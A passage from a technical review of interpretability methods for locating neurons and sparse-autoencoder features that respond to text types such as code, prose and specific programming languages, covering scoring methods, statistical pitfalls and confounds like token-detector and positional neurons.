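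The methods differed little. Averaged over models and labels, using the best layer for each, the top single neuron by mean difference had an F1 of 0.83, the same as the neuron chosen by the optimisation method. With eight neurons, mean difference scored 0.89 and optimisation 0.90. Randomly chosen single neurons, a baseline discussed later, averaged 0.57. Ranking by mean difference took 0.3 seconds, while optimisation took 53. This supports using the mean difference as a fast filter, but the comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers had already used the mean difference to make the shortlist from which the other methods chose, so no method could select a neuron that it had missed.

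If one neuron predicts "code" poorly but five together predict it well, the information may be spread over several polysemantic neurons (superposition), or "code" may be a union of narrower categories, with one neuron for Python, one for Java and so on. Checking whether the neurons are active on the same documents or on different ones can distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this does not settle every case, since a label can also be an intersection of properties, each with its own neuron. Sparse probes can also leave out neurons that matter, because a probe that already includes one neuron gains nothing from another that carries the same information.

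### Rare text types and the title neuron

Precision depends on how common the text type is in the test data. If a share $\pi$ of tokens is code and the neuron is active on a share $r$ of code tokens and a share $f$ of other tokens, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Neuron A has $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$. Its precision and F1 change as code becomes rarer, even though the neuron's behaviour on each text type stays the same:

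| Share of tokens that are code | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 11% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

When code makes up 1 percent of the text, more than two thirds of the tokens that activate the supposed code neuron are not code. A researcher who tested it on equal amounts of code and prose would report a precision of 0.98, which is correct for that sample but misleading about ordinary text. Code's share is 11 percent when there are nine equally common text types, as in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on subsets of the Pile. The AUC is the same in every row, so it does not reflect the change in precision. It is best to report $r$ and $f$, so that readers can calculate the precision for any mixture of text.

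When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of ArXiv papers, one neuron had an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its raw activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. Such a probe typically compares title tokens with a random sample of other tokens. Very few of those belong to section titles, so the neuron was inactive on nearly all of them and its F1 was high.

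The remedy is to choose comparison texts with the likely confusions in mind. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for the names of politicians. It may find a neuron for anything political if the negative examples are all names of other people, or a neuron for people if those examples are random tokens. For code, the comparison texts would include LaTeX, tables and configuration files as well as novels, because a neuron for indentation or punctuation would easily pass for a code neuron if novels were the only comparison.

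### Entropy over many text types

The scores so far compare one text type with the rest. Tang and colleagues wanted a single number for how concentrated a neuron's activity is across several languages, and proposed language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active. They estimated these rates from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The rates are then rescaled to add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of the result:

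$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The formula works for any set of text types. A neuron that is active on 40 percent of tokens in code, 5 percent in news and 5 percent in fiction has rescaled rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its LAPE is $-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.64$ nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). With three text types, LAPE ranges from 0, for a neuron active on only one type, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, for a neuron with equal rates on all three.

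If all three rates were a hundred times lower (0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 percent), the rescaled rates and the score would be the same. A neuron that is almost always inactive can therefore look highly specific because of a handful of tokens. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues set a floor at the 95th percentile of all activation rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the floor was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half the tokens of at least one language. The method ranks the neurons that reach the floor by entropy and keeps the lowest, until it has 1 percent of all neurons in the model.

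The floor limits the method mostly to neurons that are active throughout a text. The example neuron above, with its rate of 0.40 on code, would fall below it, and so would neuron B, despite an entropy of exactly 0. This restriction makes sense for languages, but it would exclude a neuron that responds only to loops or function names. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, describe LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds. The default settings also gave them different numbers of neurons for different languages, so they selected the same number, about 400, for each. That makes languages easier to compare, but it guarantees every language a set of "specific" neurons whether or not the model has any.

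A neuron with a low score can still respond to more than one language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527. Each selected neuron was therefore counted as specific to about 1.5 languages on average.

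The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the texts. Take a neuron that is active on 60 percent of tokens in any programming language and 1 percent in any kind of prose. With five kinds of prose and code as a single category, its LAPE is 0.39 out of a possible 1.79, low enough to look very specific. With code split into five languages, the same neuron scores 1.69 out of 2.30 and no longer stands out. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) note a related problem: their own selectivity score tends to be higher when there are fewer categories. That score is a neuron's association with one category divided by the sum of its associations with all of them.

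Programming languages are difficult for LAPE. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used it to select neurons for five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B and then set those neurons to zero. Zeroing the "Java neurons" raised the share of Java problems the model solved from 49.4 to 51.5 percent, and the share of JavaScript problems from 40.9 to 49.5 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to constructs and tokens that programming languages share, such as "for" and "while", which they say distort the entropy.

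### Activation times gradient

Yin and colleagues proposed a different score, Programming Language Specialization (PLS), which takes into account how much a neuron's activation matters to the loss. For neuron $n$ and language $L$ it is

$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\Big[\, |a_n(s)| \cdot \Big|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\Big| \,\Big],$$

where $D_L$ is a set of code samples in that language and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the total loss on sample $s$. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. If the loss were a straight line in the activation, setting the activation to zero would change the loss by $-a_n\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a_n$. The score is therefore a cheap estimate of the effect of removing the neuron, without having to remove it. A neuron that is very active but has no influence on the predictions scores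 near zero.

To select neurons, Yin and colleagues first discard those whose PLS is below a threshold in every language. They then discard any neuron whose highest score is less than 1.5 times its second highest, rank the neurons by highest score, and select the top 1 percent.

Because PLS uses absolute values, a neuron that lowers the loss on half of the samples and raises it equally on the other half gets a high score, even though its average effect is zero. The straight-line estimate can also be inaccurate, because setting an activation to zero is often a large change.

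PLS is not on the same scale for every language, which is a more serious problem for text types. In Llama-3.1-8B the method found 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go. Yin and colleagues explain that languages which trigger stronger activations get more neurons. If every neuron had a PLS 1.6 times as high on Python as on any other language, just because activations or gradients are larger there, every neuron would pass the 1.5 test as a Python neuron, although none would be more specialised than any other. Longer samples could have a similar effect, because $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is a sum over tokens and not an average. Dividing each score by the average for that language would remove a uniform difference between languages.

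### Testing half a million neurons at once

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If none of them distinguished code from prose and a researcher tested each one at $p < 0.01$, about 4,588 would pass by chance. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require a $p$ below about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ for each neuron.

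Knauer and colleagues use a method that is less strict when units are correlated. They shuffle the labels, recompute every unit's score, and record the highest. They repeat this many times to find how high a score chance can produce anywhere in the network, and a unit passes only if its real score exceeds nearly all the recorded ones. In a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital data, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons passed.

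Correcting for multiple tests is necessary, but with large samples it does not help much. The null hypothesis is that a neuron's activations have the same distribution on code and on prose, which is false for almost any neuron, if only because code and prose contain different tokens. With enough text, nearly every neuron will pass even a very strict threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, argues that interpretability findings should be treated as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty and tested against specific alternative explanations. For a supposed code neuron, one alternative is that it responds to brackets wherever they occur.

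### Tokens from the same document

Most statistical tests assume independent observations. The tokens of one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, and every activation depends on earlier tokens, so counting each token as a separate case violates that assumption. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same error in studies that count many measurements from one animal as separate cases. He found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

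The size of the error depends on the correlation $\rho$ between tokens of the same document. With $m$ tokens per document, the variance of the overall mean is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent tokens. If $m$ is 512 and $\rho$ is 0.05, the factor is about 27. A thousand such documents contain 512,000 tokens but estimate the mean about as precisely as 19,000 independent tokens would, and a t-statistic computed over tokens would be about five times too large. The correlation is likely to be much higher for context neurons, which are active on most tokens of some documents and few of others.

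The simplest solution is to reduce each document to one number per unit and run the test on documents. In a permutation test, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole documents, never between tokens. Documents can also be related, as when files from the same software repository share authors, names and often copied passages, so it is safer to treat each repository as one independent observation.

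### Selecting and testing on the same data

Ranking units by score and then reporting the top units' scores from the same sample exaggerates the effect, because some of those units scored high by chance. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping and show that it can produce apparent effects in data that contain only noise. The journalist Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that they found it in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in one year.

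With so many units, the exaggeration can be large. If there were 458,752 independent units, none of which distinguished code from prose, and 200 documents of each type, the standard error of the difference in means would be 0.1 standard deviations. The top unit would be about 4.7 standard errors above zero, so it would appear to differ by almost half a standard deviation. The top 1 percent of units would appear to differ by 0.27 standard deviations on average, although the expected difference on new documents would be zero for all of them.

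Selection can also happen less obviously, for instance if a researcher removes outlying documents or merges text types after seeing the scores. Gurnee and colleagues computed F1 on held-out data, but when comparing selection methods they reported the layer with the highest held-out score for each model and label. Picking the best of up to 32 layers this way raises the averages a little. Scoring the chosen layer on a third set of documents, used only after the choice, would avoid this increase.

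Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested how consistent their selection was by splitting the sentence pairs for each grammatical phenomenon in half and selecting the top 1 percent of units separately on each half. The two selections overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap fell to 1.03 percent, about what two random selections would share. The same check would be easy to run for text types.

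A flaw shared by both halves of the data can produce stable selections and good held-out scores. If all the code comes from GitHub and all the prose from books, a unit that responds to licence notices will score well on held-out documents from the same sources. Testing it on code from textbooks or forum posts, which rarely carry such notices, would show that it doesn't respond to code in general.

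## Units found for code, prose and other text types

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that identify a text type. They noted that the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading systems in 2023. All seven learned from the same data in the same order, so they are closer to one model at seven sizes than to seven independent cases.

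The labels for text types came in three sets of nine:

| Label | Categories | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML | 5,397 |
| Natural language | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | 28,084 |
| Source within the Pile | ArXiv, Enron emails, FreeLaw, GitHub, Hacker News, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, USPTO, Wikipedia | 8,413 |

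The natural-language texts were all proceedings of the European Parliament. Each probe separated one category from the other eight in its set, so a neuron for Go had to distinguish Go from languages such as Java and C++, not just from English.

### Context neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues used the probes to find several context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one text type or language and on few tokens outside it. They describe three in detail, for French, Go code and US patents. The Go neuron is number 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model. It is active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword.

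Gurnee and colleagues had expected to find dedicated neurons for properties such as text type. A detail that occurs only in Python and one that occurs only in romance novels can share a neuron with little interference. But the text type itself affects the prediction of nearly every token, so interference with it would worsen many predictions. Evidence for the text type also accumulates over many tokens, so a model may represent it as a matter of degree, and such quantities are harder to store in superposition. The context neurons fit this reasoning, but Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is extremely difficult to prove that any of these neurons has a single meaning.

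They give 21 further examples, but show each kind in only one model size. The neurons for natural languages come from the smallest model, those for programming languages from the 1-billion-parameter model, and those for Pile sources from the largest. The examples show that such neurons exist, but not that every model has all of them.

The French neuron might also respond to something narrower than French. Gurnee and colleagues note that the parliamentary texts share a style and a range of topics, which a probe could detect instead of the language. Style alone can't explain how a neuron separates French from German speeches in the same parliament, but a neuron for formal French would have passed the test as easily as a neuron for French in general.

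### Comments, names and the model's own categories

Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, the ordinary English notes that programmers leave in their code. The French neuron is active on French names and other words strongly associated with France, even in texts that are not in French.

Both exceptions lower a neuron's scores. If comments made up 20 percent of the tokens in a sample of code, a neuron that was active on all the remaining tokens would have a recall of 0.8, and one might conclude that it responded to only some kinds of code. French names in English text would likewise lower the French neuron's precision. Both count as errors because the labels apply to whole documents, while a neuron's activation can change from one token to the next.

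The exceptions make sense given what helps a model predict the next token. Inside a code comment, the next word is probably English, whatever the language of the file. After a French name in an English article, another French word is more likely than usual. The French neuron's activation may therefore track how likely French is at that point more closely than whether the document is in French. Gurnee and colleagues consider the exceptions compatible with the neurons' main role, but also a sign of how poorly human categories can match a network's own.

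A less interesting explanation for the same exceptions is that a neuron responds mainly to the last few tokens, since comments contain few tokens typical of code and French names contain letter sequences typical of French. Plotting the activation across the start and end of a comment could help test this. If the activation dropped at the comment marker and recovered at the end of the comment, the neuron would probably depend on the syntax of the file. A gradual change over several words would suggest that it adds up evidence from recent tokens.

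The probes did worst on HTML and XML, whose files are often mostly plain text between tags. Gurnee and colleagues had no way to remove this text beyond skipping the first 50 tokens.

### Changes with model size

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether larger models use fewer neurons per property by training probes on 256 neurons and reducing the number step by step to one. If a probe on one neuron does almost as well as a probe on 256, the representation is sparse. On average, representations became sparser as the models grew. The trend appeared for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation, but was largely absent for parts of speech and compound words. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest token properties.

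Gurnee and colleagues propose two processes that work against each other. Larger models also learn rarer and less useful properties, so some text types get a neuron of their own only above a certain model size. But a larger model can also replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones. In their example, a small model might have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. The best single neuron for "capital letters" would then score lower in the large model, even though it makes finer distinctions.

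The same could happen to a general code neuron if a larger model split it into neurons for scripts, configuration files and so on. A low single-neuron score for a broad text type is therefore weak evidence that a large model does not represent that type.

The larger models also have more neurons, 524,288 in the largest compared with 12,288 in the smallest. The best neuron in a larger pool would tend to score higher even if the models were organised in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores for parts of speech and compound words improved little in the larger models. A single neuron also seems to matter less as models grow. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the largest.

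Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4, but acknowledged that they might have missed something that appears only in larger models. Most later work on programming languages uses models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it does not extend the trend to much larger models.

### The layers where programming-language neurons lie

Kargaran and colleagues compared 11 programming languages and English in two 32-layer models. Llama-3.1-8B is a general model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and code. CodeLlama-7B started from the weights of Llama 2 and was trained on another 500 billion tokens, most of them code. The researchers used up to 50,000 GitHub files for each programming language and Wikipedia articles for English. They selected neurons by LAPE, the entropy score described above, so each selected neuron was active on more than half of the tokens in at least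 one language.

Kargaran and colleagues selected 1,400 neurons per language to see which layers they were in. In both models, most were in layers 0 to 4, with a second, smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Many of the selected neurons counted as specific to more than one language. Those specific to a single programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31, the top layers. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to the top layers having to turn the model's internal representation into a next token in the right language.

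The large group in the bottom layers may be due in large part to composition effects. After only a few layers, the model has combined little information from distant tokens, so the current token and its neighbours probably influence each neuron strongly. A neuron that activates on white space and punctuation could easily pass the threshold for several languages with a similar layout.

In the Pythia models, by contrast, context neurons were mostly in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and different selection methods. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the few best classifiers, while Kargaran and colleagues counted the 1,400 neurons they had selected for each language. A model could have its best neurons for a language in the middle layers and many more moderately selective ones in the bottom layers. Applying both methods to the same model would show whether this is the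 case.

Yin and colleagues don't give the layer positions of their programming-language neurons, but they measured how similarly each layer represents programs in different languages. They took pairs of functions that solve the same problem in different languages, such as Python and Java, averaged the layer's vectors over the tokens of each function, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialised for code, it was highest in layers 31 to 43.

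They also trained linear classifiers to predict each token's role in the program's syntax, such as part of a loop or of a function definition. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest at layer 9 in the Llama model and layer 36 in the Qwen model, and then recovered. Yin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent what a program does and contain less detail about how a particular language expresses it.

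This agrees with the neuron counts for Llama-3.1-8B, since layers 8 to 15 fall between the two groups that Kargaran and colleagues found. But they got a different result when they compared parallel programs. They counted how often a program was more similar to its counterpart in another language than to any other program, and this share rose through almost all layers, to about 0.9 near the top.

Two programs can have a high cosine similarity just because a layer represents all code in much the same way, whereas the second measure requires a match between particular programs. For the second measure, however, the parallel programs had the same variable names and usually the same comments, which made the counterparts easier to recognise. The middle layers plausibly depend least on the programming language, but the evidence is not conclusive.

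### How many neurons belong to each language

Yin and colleagues counted neurons for five languages. They used PLS, their score based on activations and gradients, on both models, and also applied LAPE to the Llama model:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE | Llama-3.1-8B, PLS | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2,752 | 4,656 | 9,400 |
| C++ | 2,549 | 2,290 | 1,931 |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | 1,148 | 1,463 |
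| Java | 1,693 | 1,008 | 1,809 |
| Go | 1,260 | 315 | 6,110 |

Both scores rank the languages in the same order in the Llama model, but Python has about twice as many neurons as Go under LAPE and almost 15 times as many under PLS. Go ranks last in the Llama model but second in the Qwen model. These counts depend on the score, model and data, so we shouldn't read them as how much machinery a language needs.

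By PLS, the neurons in the table make up less than 0.7 percent of the Llama model and less than 0.5 percent of the Qwen model. Low percentages are expected because the method keeps only the top 1 percent of neurons. The percentages also imply a total of about 1.37 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, three times the number in the hidden layers of its feed-forward blocks. Yin and colleagues also count units in the attention layers as neurons.

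The two groups disagree about how easy it is to isolate a language. Kargaran and colleagues found it difficult for C# and Java in Llama-3.1-8B, and to some extent for C++ and HTML. When they removed the neurons selected for these languages, the effect was less specific to the intended language than it was for others. They connect this with the results on parallel programs, where C# matched the other languages best overall, though by a small margin over Java and the rest of the C family. They could not isolate any programming language well in CodeLlama. They suspect that its code-heavy training led to more sharing between languages, but add that this needs testing on other models.

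Yin and colleagues report specialised neurons for all five of their languages, including Java, in both models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was also trained extensively on code, so their result counts somewhat against the idea that such training prevents specialisation. But the comparison is weak because the model is more than four times as large as CodeLlama-7B and the scores differ.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of languages. Yin and colleagues did not include C#, so a neuron that responds equally to Java and C# would look specific to Java in their data, but not in a comparison that included both. PLS is also a less strict test of exclusivity, because a neuron's score on its main language needs to be only 1.5 times its score on the next-highest language.

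### Fiction, news and other prose

There is much less evidence for prose genres than for code. The studies by Gurnee, Kargaran and Yin and their colleagues together cover 12 programming and markup languages, eight of them in at least two studies. Only Gurnee and colleagues compared several kinds of prose. Their sources include court opinions, patents, scientific abstracts and encyclopaedia articles, but no fiction, poetry or news. Their most conversational sources are business email and comments on Hacker News, a technology forum. Kargaran and colleagues used only Wikipedia for prose, and Yin and colleagues used no prose.

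The patent neuron is the best example of a neuron that responds to a prose genre. The comparison texts included research papers and medical abstracts, so it can't simply be responding to technical subjects. It could still depend on stock patent phrases, such as "the present invention". A harder test would compare descriptions of the same inventions from patents and magazine articles, with those phrases removed.

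Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) looked for features connected with storytelling in a model trained to write novels (*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*). Their company, Pageshift Entertainment, trained the 14-billion-parameter model using about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. To look for the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 82,944 features on the model's activations.

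A language model first read 3,600 of the model's outputs and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which came to 1,632 after the removal of duplicates. It then marked the tokens that expressed each label, and the researchers ranked features partly by how active they were on and around those tokens. For the most promising features, they constructed pairs of possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace", and measured how much the feature shifted the model's preference between them. Finally, they examined the feature's activations in the surrounding text. They kept six patterns:

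| Pattern | Passages tested | Mean effect | Share in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | +0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | +0.527 | 83% |
| Search for a hidden truth | 32 | +0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | +0.138 | 61% |
| Secrets and the uncanny | 32 | +0.018 | 44% |
| Explanation of plot and premise (several features) | 216 | +0.016 | 53% |

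The effect is on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.847 means removing the feature divides the odds of the expected word, relative to the alternative, by about 2.3. At 0.016, the odds change by less than 2 percent. If the features had no consistent effect, about half of the passages would show an effect in the expected direction by chance, and only the first two rows are clearly above that. These features had passed an earlier test of their effects, which makes high figures more likely.

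The larger problem for our purposes is that Zierstek and colleagues did not compare fiction with other text types. A feature for danger and conflict might be just as active in a news report about a war. The features in the last row were active in explanations of how a plot or character develops, and such explanations are closer to outlines than to stories. At most, the study identifies features that distinguish one part of a book from another.

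*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature that is active on sports statistics in a model that sorts news articles by topic. Sports statistics are a topic within news, and we cannot tell from this example whether the feature would also respond to a table of results in an encyclopaedia.

Labels in public directories need checking before they are treated as additional evidence. On Neuronpedia, a feature from layer 2 of Pythia-70M has a label generated by GPT-4o mini, "lines of code or structured references within a programming context". The page gives the feature a density of about 1.3 percent but shows no passage that activates it. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "ismus", "aceae" and "deserves". The label could still be correct, because a feature can respond to code and promote unrelated tokens, but nothing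 on the page confirms it.

### Code against prose as an easy case

Code differs from prose in its words, punctuation and layout, so a unit that responds to any of these can separate the two. The hypothetical neuron described earlier responds only to opening parentheses, which make up 5 percent of the tokens in code and 0.5 percent in prose. A document of 512 tokens would contain, on average, about 26 opening parentheses if it is code and 2 or 3 if it is prose. If parentheses occurred independently of one another, a rule that classified every document with at least 10 of them as code would be wrong for fewer than one document in a thousand. The neuron's average activation over a document would therefore make it look like an almost perfect code neuron, even though it responds to only one token.

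Gurnee and colleagues used document averages to find their context neurons, so they could have mistaken a neuron like the parenthesis neuron for a context neuron. To guard against this, they then recorded the activation at every token. A context neuron is active on most tokens in its text type, unlike the parenthesis neuron. But this check does not rule out a neuron that responds to a large group of tokens common in code, such as all punctuation and white space.

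The results of Kargaran and colleagues suggest that prose is easier to separate from code than programming languages are from one another. English was the only language for which they found clearly effective neurons in CodeLlama, and it was also easy to isolate in Llama-3.1-8B. They note that in research on natural languages, by contrast, English neurons are usually the hard ones to isolate without affecting other languages. The comparison between English and code is not entirely fair, because English was one category while code was split into eleven, and LAPE misses neurons for code in general when code is divided so finely.

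This makes the narrower comparisons more informative. Go and Java share many keywords and symbols, and patents and research papers are both technical English, so a unit that separates either pair must depend on something more specific than the difference between code and prose. But even these pairs differ in vocabulary. A useful control would be a simple classifier that uses only how often each token occurs in a document. If it separates patents from papers as well as the patent neuron does, the neuron's score alone is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond word frequencies.

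## Comparisons that hold words, topic and position constant

If a neuron's average activation is three times as high on code as on prose, the neuron could be responding to any difference between the two. Code has more punctuation and white space, shorter lines and shorter documents, and it also differs from prose in topic and predictability. Researchers can separate some of these causes by analyzing activations they have already recorded. To separate the others, they need texts that differ in only one respect.

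### Composition and within-token effects

The calculation starts from the fact that a unit's average over a text type is a weighted average over tokens. Let $q_C(v)$ be the share of code tokens that are the token $v$, and $m_C(v)$ the unit's mean activation on $v$ in code. Let $q_P(v)$ and $m_P(v)$ be the same quantities for prose. The two means are

$$\bar a_C = \sum_v q_C(v)\,m_C(v), \qquad \bar a_P = \sum_v q_P(v)\,m_P(v).$$

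For each token, we can write the difference in two ways:

$$q_C m_C - q_P m_P = (q_C - q_P)\,m_C + q_P\,(m_C - m_P) = (q_C - q_P)\,m_P + q_C\,(m_C - m_P).$$

Averaging the two versions and summing over tokens gives

$$\bar a_C - \bar a_P = \underbrace{\sum_v (q_C - q_P)\,\frac{m_C + m_P}{2}}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_v \frac{q_C + q_P}{2}\,(m_C - m_P)}_{\text{within-token effect}}.$$

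Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition and use it, for example, to measure how much of the difference in death rates between two countries comes from their age structures.

Suppose a unit outputs 2.0 on punctuation and 0.2 on words, in any text. If code is 60 percent punctuation and prose 15 percent, its mean is $0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.28$ on code and $0.15 \times 2.0 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.47$ on prose. The ratio is 2.7, although the unit doesn't respond to text type. This is unit X in the table. Units Y and Z have the same two means, but for different reasons.

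| Unit | Punctuation in code | Words in code | Punctuation in prose | Words in prose | Composition effect | Within-token effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Y | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Z | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

For unit Z, the split depends on the choice of weights. If we weight the within-token differences by prose's mix of tokens, they account for 0.225 of the total of 0.81, or 28 percent. With code's mix, they account for 0.45, or 56 percent. Averaging the two is a convention, and reporting both is more informative.

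A real analysis needs more than the two classes of token in the example. Code contains words such as "int" and "self", while prose contains words such as "she" and "yesterday". If all words form one class, a unit that responds only to "int" will appear to respond differently to words in code. The sum should therefore run over individual tokens. Some tokens, such as a run of twelve spaces, occur so rarely in prose that $m_P(v)$ is unknown. Their contribution to the difference has to be reported separately, because it cannot be divided without $m_P(v)$.

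First-layer neurons in the Pythia models provide a simple check of the calculation. Because they depend only on the current token, their within-token effect must be zero apart from rounding. Their composition effect can be large, even in an untrained network, because random weights also give different tokens different activations.

A unit may respond differently to the same token in code and in prose because the neighbouring tokens, the token's position or the topic differ, so this difference alone isn't evidence that the unit responds to text type.

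### Generic neurons that imitate a response to text type

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, described several kinds of neuron that could easily mislead someone comparing averages. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity outputs zero for any negative input, so they could count a neuron as active whenever its output was positive, without having to choose a threshold.

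Many neurons in the first half of the network detected particular tokens. A neuron counted as a detector if it was active at least 95 percent of the time its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 detectors. Each detector's tokens were mostly variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 10, for example, detected "he", "him" and "himself", capitalized or not.

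That neuron would look like a fiction neuron in a comparison of novels with patents or code, since novels use these pronouns far more often. A detector for "title" could be mistaken for an HTML neuron. Because such neurons are active on nearly every occurrence of their tokens, regardless of context, most of the difference between text types would be a composition effect. The detectors also seem to perform the same generic function in every text type. For more than 80 percent of them, the vector they add to the residual stream points away from the token they detect. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information about the current token once it is no longer useful.

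Voita and colleagues found similar neurons for sequences of two and three tokens. Splitting the activation difference between text types token by token would misclassify these neurons as text-type-specific. For example, a neuron that detects a closing parenthesis followed by a semicolon is active on semicolons in code but not in prose, so it has a large within-token effect. Comparing only occurrences with the same preceding token would remove that effect. Researchers can also match on two or three preceding tokens, but each additional token leaves fewer occurrences to compare.

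Other neurons depend on position. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran sequences of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of code through the models. They then calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the position,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[ f_t \ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence, $f_t$ is how often the neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. They called a neuron positional if $I$ was above 0.05. Some of these neurons were active if and only if the position fell within certain ranges, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them together covered every possible position.

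A neuron can fall below this threshold and still distort a comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 percent of tokens in the first half of a sequence and 20 percent in the second, which gives an $I$ of about 0.024. If the code files in the sample fill only the first half of the model's context and the prose fills all of it, the neuron will be active on 40 percent of code tokens and 30 percent of prose tokens. Using sequences of equal length, or comparing activations only at the same positions, removes the problem. Positional neurons may be less common in Pythia, which encodes only relative distances inside its attention heads, than in OPT, which receives each token's absolute position as input. Voita and colleagues tested only OPT models.

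They also found that many neurons in the first half of the network were never active on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the neurons were "dead" in this sense. Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the sample. This one included code, court opinions and medical abstracts but not patents, so a neuron that responded only to patents would have seemed dead. A nearly dead neuron that happens to be active in a single document will look perfectly specific to that document's text type.

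### Matching the texts

No single comparison can hold everything constant. The main designs differ in what they match:

| Comparison | Held constant | Still free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same token in two text types | the current token | preceding tokens, topic, position, predictability |
| The same content in two languages | facts, topic, genre | tokens, script, grammar, length |
| The same word in slang and literal use | the word, the language, usually the source | meaning, topic, emotion, attitude |
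| Comments and code in one file | author, project, programming language | tokens, grammar, purpose |
| The same content in two genres | facts, topic | vocabulary, sentence structure, length |
| A text and the same text shuffled | how often each token occurs | order, predictability |

### "Return" in Go and in other languages

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same-token comparison to their context neurons. For each token, they broke down the neuron's activations by text type and looked for the tokens with the largest differences. They found that their Go neuron is active on "return" only in Go. They suggest that such neurons help the model disambiguate tokens, since the same keyword is followed by different code in each language.

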